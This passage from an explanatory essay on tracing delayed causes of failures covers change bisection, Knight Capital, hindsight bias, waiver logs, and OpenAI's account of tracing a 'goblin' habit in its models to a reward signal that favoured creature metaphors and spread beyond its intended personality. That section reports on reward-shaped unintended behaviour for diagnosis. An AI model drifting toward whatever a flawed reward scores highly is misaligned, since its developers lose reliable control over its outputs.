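| Two changes that do harm only together | The later change | Both |
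| Two changes that each do the same harm | The earlier change | Neither |

The middle row resembles Knight Capital, where the fault needed both the count broken in 2005 and the setting reused in 2012. Bisecting the history would have led an engineer to the 2012 change. Removing changes one at a time would have pointed to both years, because restoring the count would also have stopped the endless orders. When either of two changes is enough to cause the same harm, investigators have to remove both together to find them, and 160 changes make 12,720 pairs. They have to use what they know about the system to choose which pairs to try.

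### Tracing a habit across model versions

A language model's behaviour is harder to bisect, because each version comes from a long training run that is expensive to repeat. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes tracing a habit by comparing groups of answers instead. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, which did not seem alarming, and it rose further with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

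OpenAI then looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other:

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

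That still did not explain the goblins in ordinary answers. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy answers. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as training material, which probably reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, so someone who began the investigation with that model would have found no such personality to suspect.

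### Four checks on a delayed cause

An investigator who suspects a particular cause can make four checks. They resemble some of the considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether an exposure causes a disease. The goblin case passes some of these checks more clearly than others.

| Check | Evidence in the goblin case |
|---|---|
| The suspected change came first, by a plausible interval | Mentions rose after GPT-5.1, but may have started earlier |
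| A group without the change shows less of the effect | Other personalities mentioned goblins far less often |
| Greater exposure goes with a larger effect | Mentions rose as training continued |
| Reversing the change brings improvement | Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality |

The drop after the personality was retired does not show that the reward was responsible, because retiring the personality also removed its instructions. A better test would be to train a new model without the reward or the creature-filled data, but OpenAI's April 2026 account gives no results for such a model. The comparison of answers to the same tasks is stronger evidence because it directly shows what the reward favoured.

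Timing can rule out a possible cause but rarely proves one. For example, most of the decline in one engineer's Claude Code logs came before 4 March, so the changes Anthropic later identified could not have caused that part. But if 160 changes that played no role in a failure each have a 5% chance of matching its timing, about eight will match. If an independent check also has a 5% chance of wrongly implicating each change, usually none of the 160 will be implicated by both timing and the check.

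When nobody kept a comparison group, an investigator can check whether the effect grows with exposure to the change. If a company cut reviews by different amounts in different teams, and the cuts caused failures, the teams with the deepest cuts should have the most additional failures. Managers may have made the deepest cuts where the work was already going badly, though, so the investigator should also compare the teams' earlier records. Hohnhold and colleagues checked whether the effect grew with exposure to support their findings on ads.

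Restoring a control to see whether incidents fall can mislead, because people usually do it after an unusually bad month. If a team averages five incidents a month and restores a control after a month with ten, the next month will probably be better even if the control does nothing. Restoring it in a random half of teams avoids this problem, if the others can safely wait. The investigator must also allow time for recovery, as in the earlier example of stacked fixes.

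### Judging warnings without knowing the outcome

These checks concern whether a change caused a failure. Whether somebody should have foreseen it is a separate question, and hindsight bias distorts the answer because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether knowing that a flood had occurred changes how people judge a decision about flood precautions. Some participants had to decide whether a city should take a precaution before anyone knew if there would be a flood. Three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others read similar evidence after being told that a flood had occurred, and a majority judged the city negligent for not having taken the same precaution. This group also gave a higher estimate of how likely the flood had been. The evidence was presented to the first group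 as an administrative hearing and to the second as a trial, so the setting may account for part of the difference.

A procedure meant to counteract hindsight bias made no significant difference, so reminding investigators to beware of it is probably not enough. It would be better to hide the outcome from them. A company could take the alert that came before a failure, mix it with 19 similar alerts that led to nothing, and ask engineers who do not know the case which ones they would have acted on. If they pick that alert no more often than the others, the original staff probably made a reasonable decision. The test takes several people a few hours, though it may be hard to find engineers who have not heard about a famous failure.

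### Records that make tracing possible

Investigators can only suspect a loosening if they know it happened. A code history shows that somebody changed a program, but it seldom shows that a manager waived a drill or that a reviewer started skipping certain files. A log of waived controls fills that gap. For the invented online shop, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Second review of every code change |
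| Date and extent | Dropped on 10 January for all code |
| Owner | Head of payments engineering |
| Reason | Slows releases and seldom finds serious mistakes |
| Expected lag | Up to a year, since some code runs only when the shop adds new features |
| Measure to watch | Share of planted mistakes that the reviewer catches |
| Expiry date | 10 July, when the second review returns unless the owner renews the waiver |

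A later investigator can use the expected lag to decide how far back to look. If six of 160 recent changes loosened a control, the investigator can start with those six. When a waiver reaches its expiry date, somebody has to justify it again, which might have helped with OpenAI's exemption of its cybersecurity tests from product safeguards. Until then, the owner is responsible for checking the measure. GitLab's explanation of its untested backups supports naming an owner, but one case can't show how much difference a full log would make.

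An entry takes a few minutes to write, so most of the time goes into renewals. If owners renew everything without looking, the log only gives the appearance of control. The log also omits loosenings that nobody decided on, such as when the same reviewers have to handle more work. Teams can catch some of these by reviewing a control whenever the work it covers has grown by, say, half.

Managers should also record when they apply each fix and leave enough time between fixes to see what each one does. The right interval depends on how quickly the system responds. Three days may be enough after a change to a busy website, but a plant that has neglected its maintenance may need months. If people are still being harmed, managers should apply every fix that is likely to help without waiting. Once the harm has stopped, they should remove the less certain fixes one at a time, starting where a mistake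 would be easiest to reverse.
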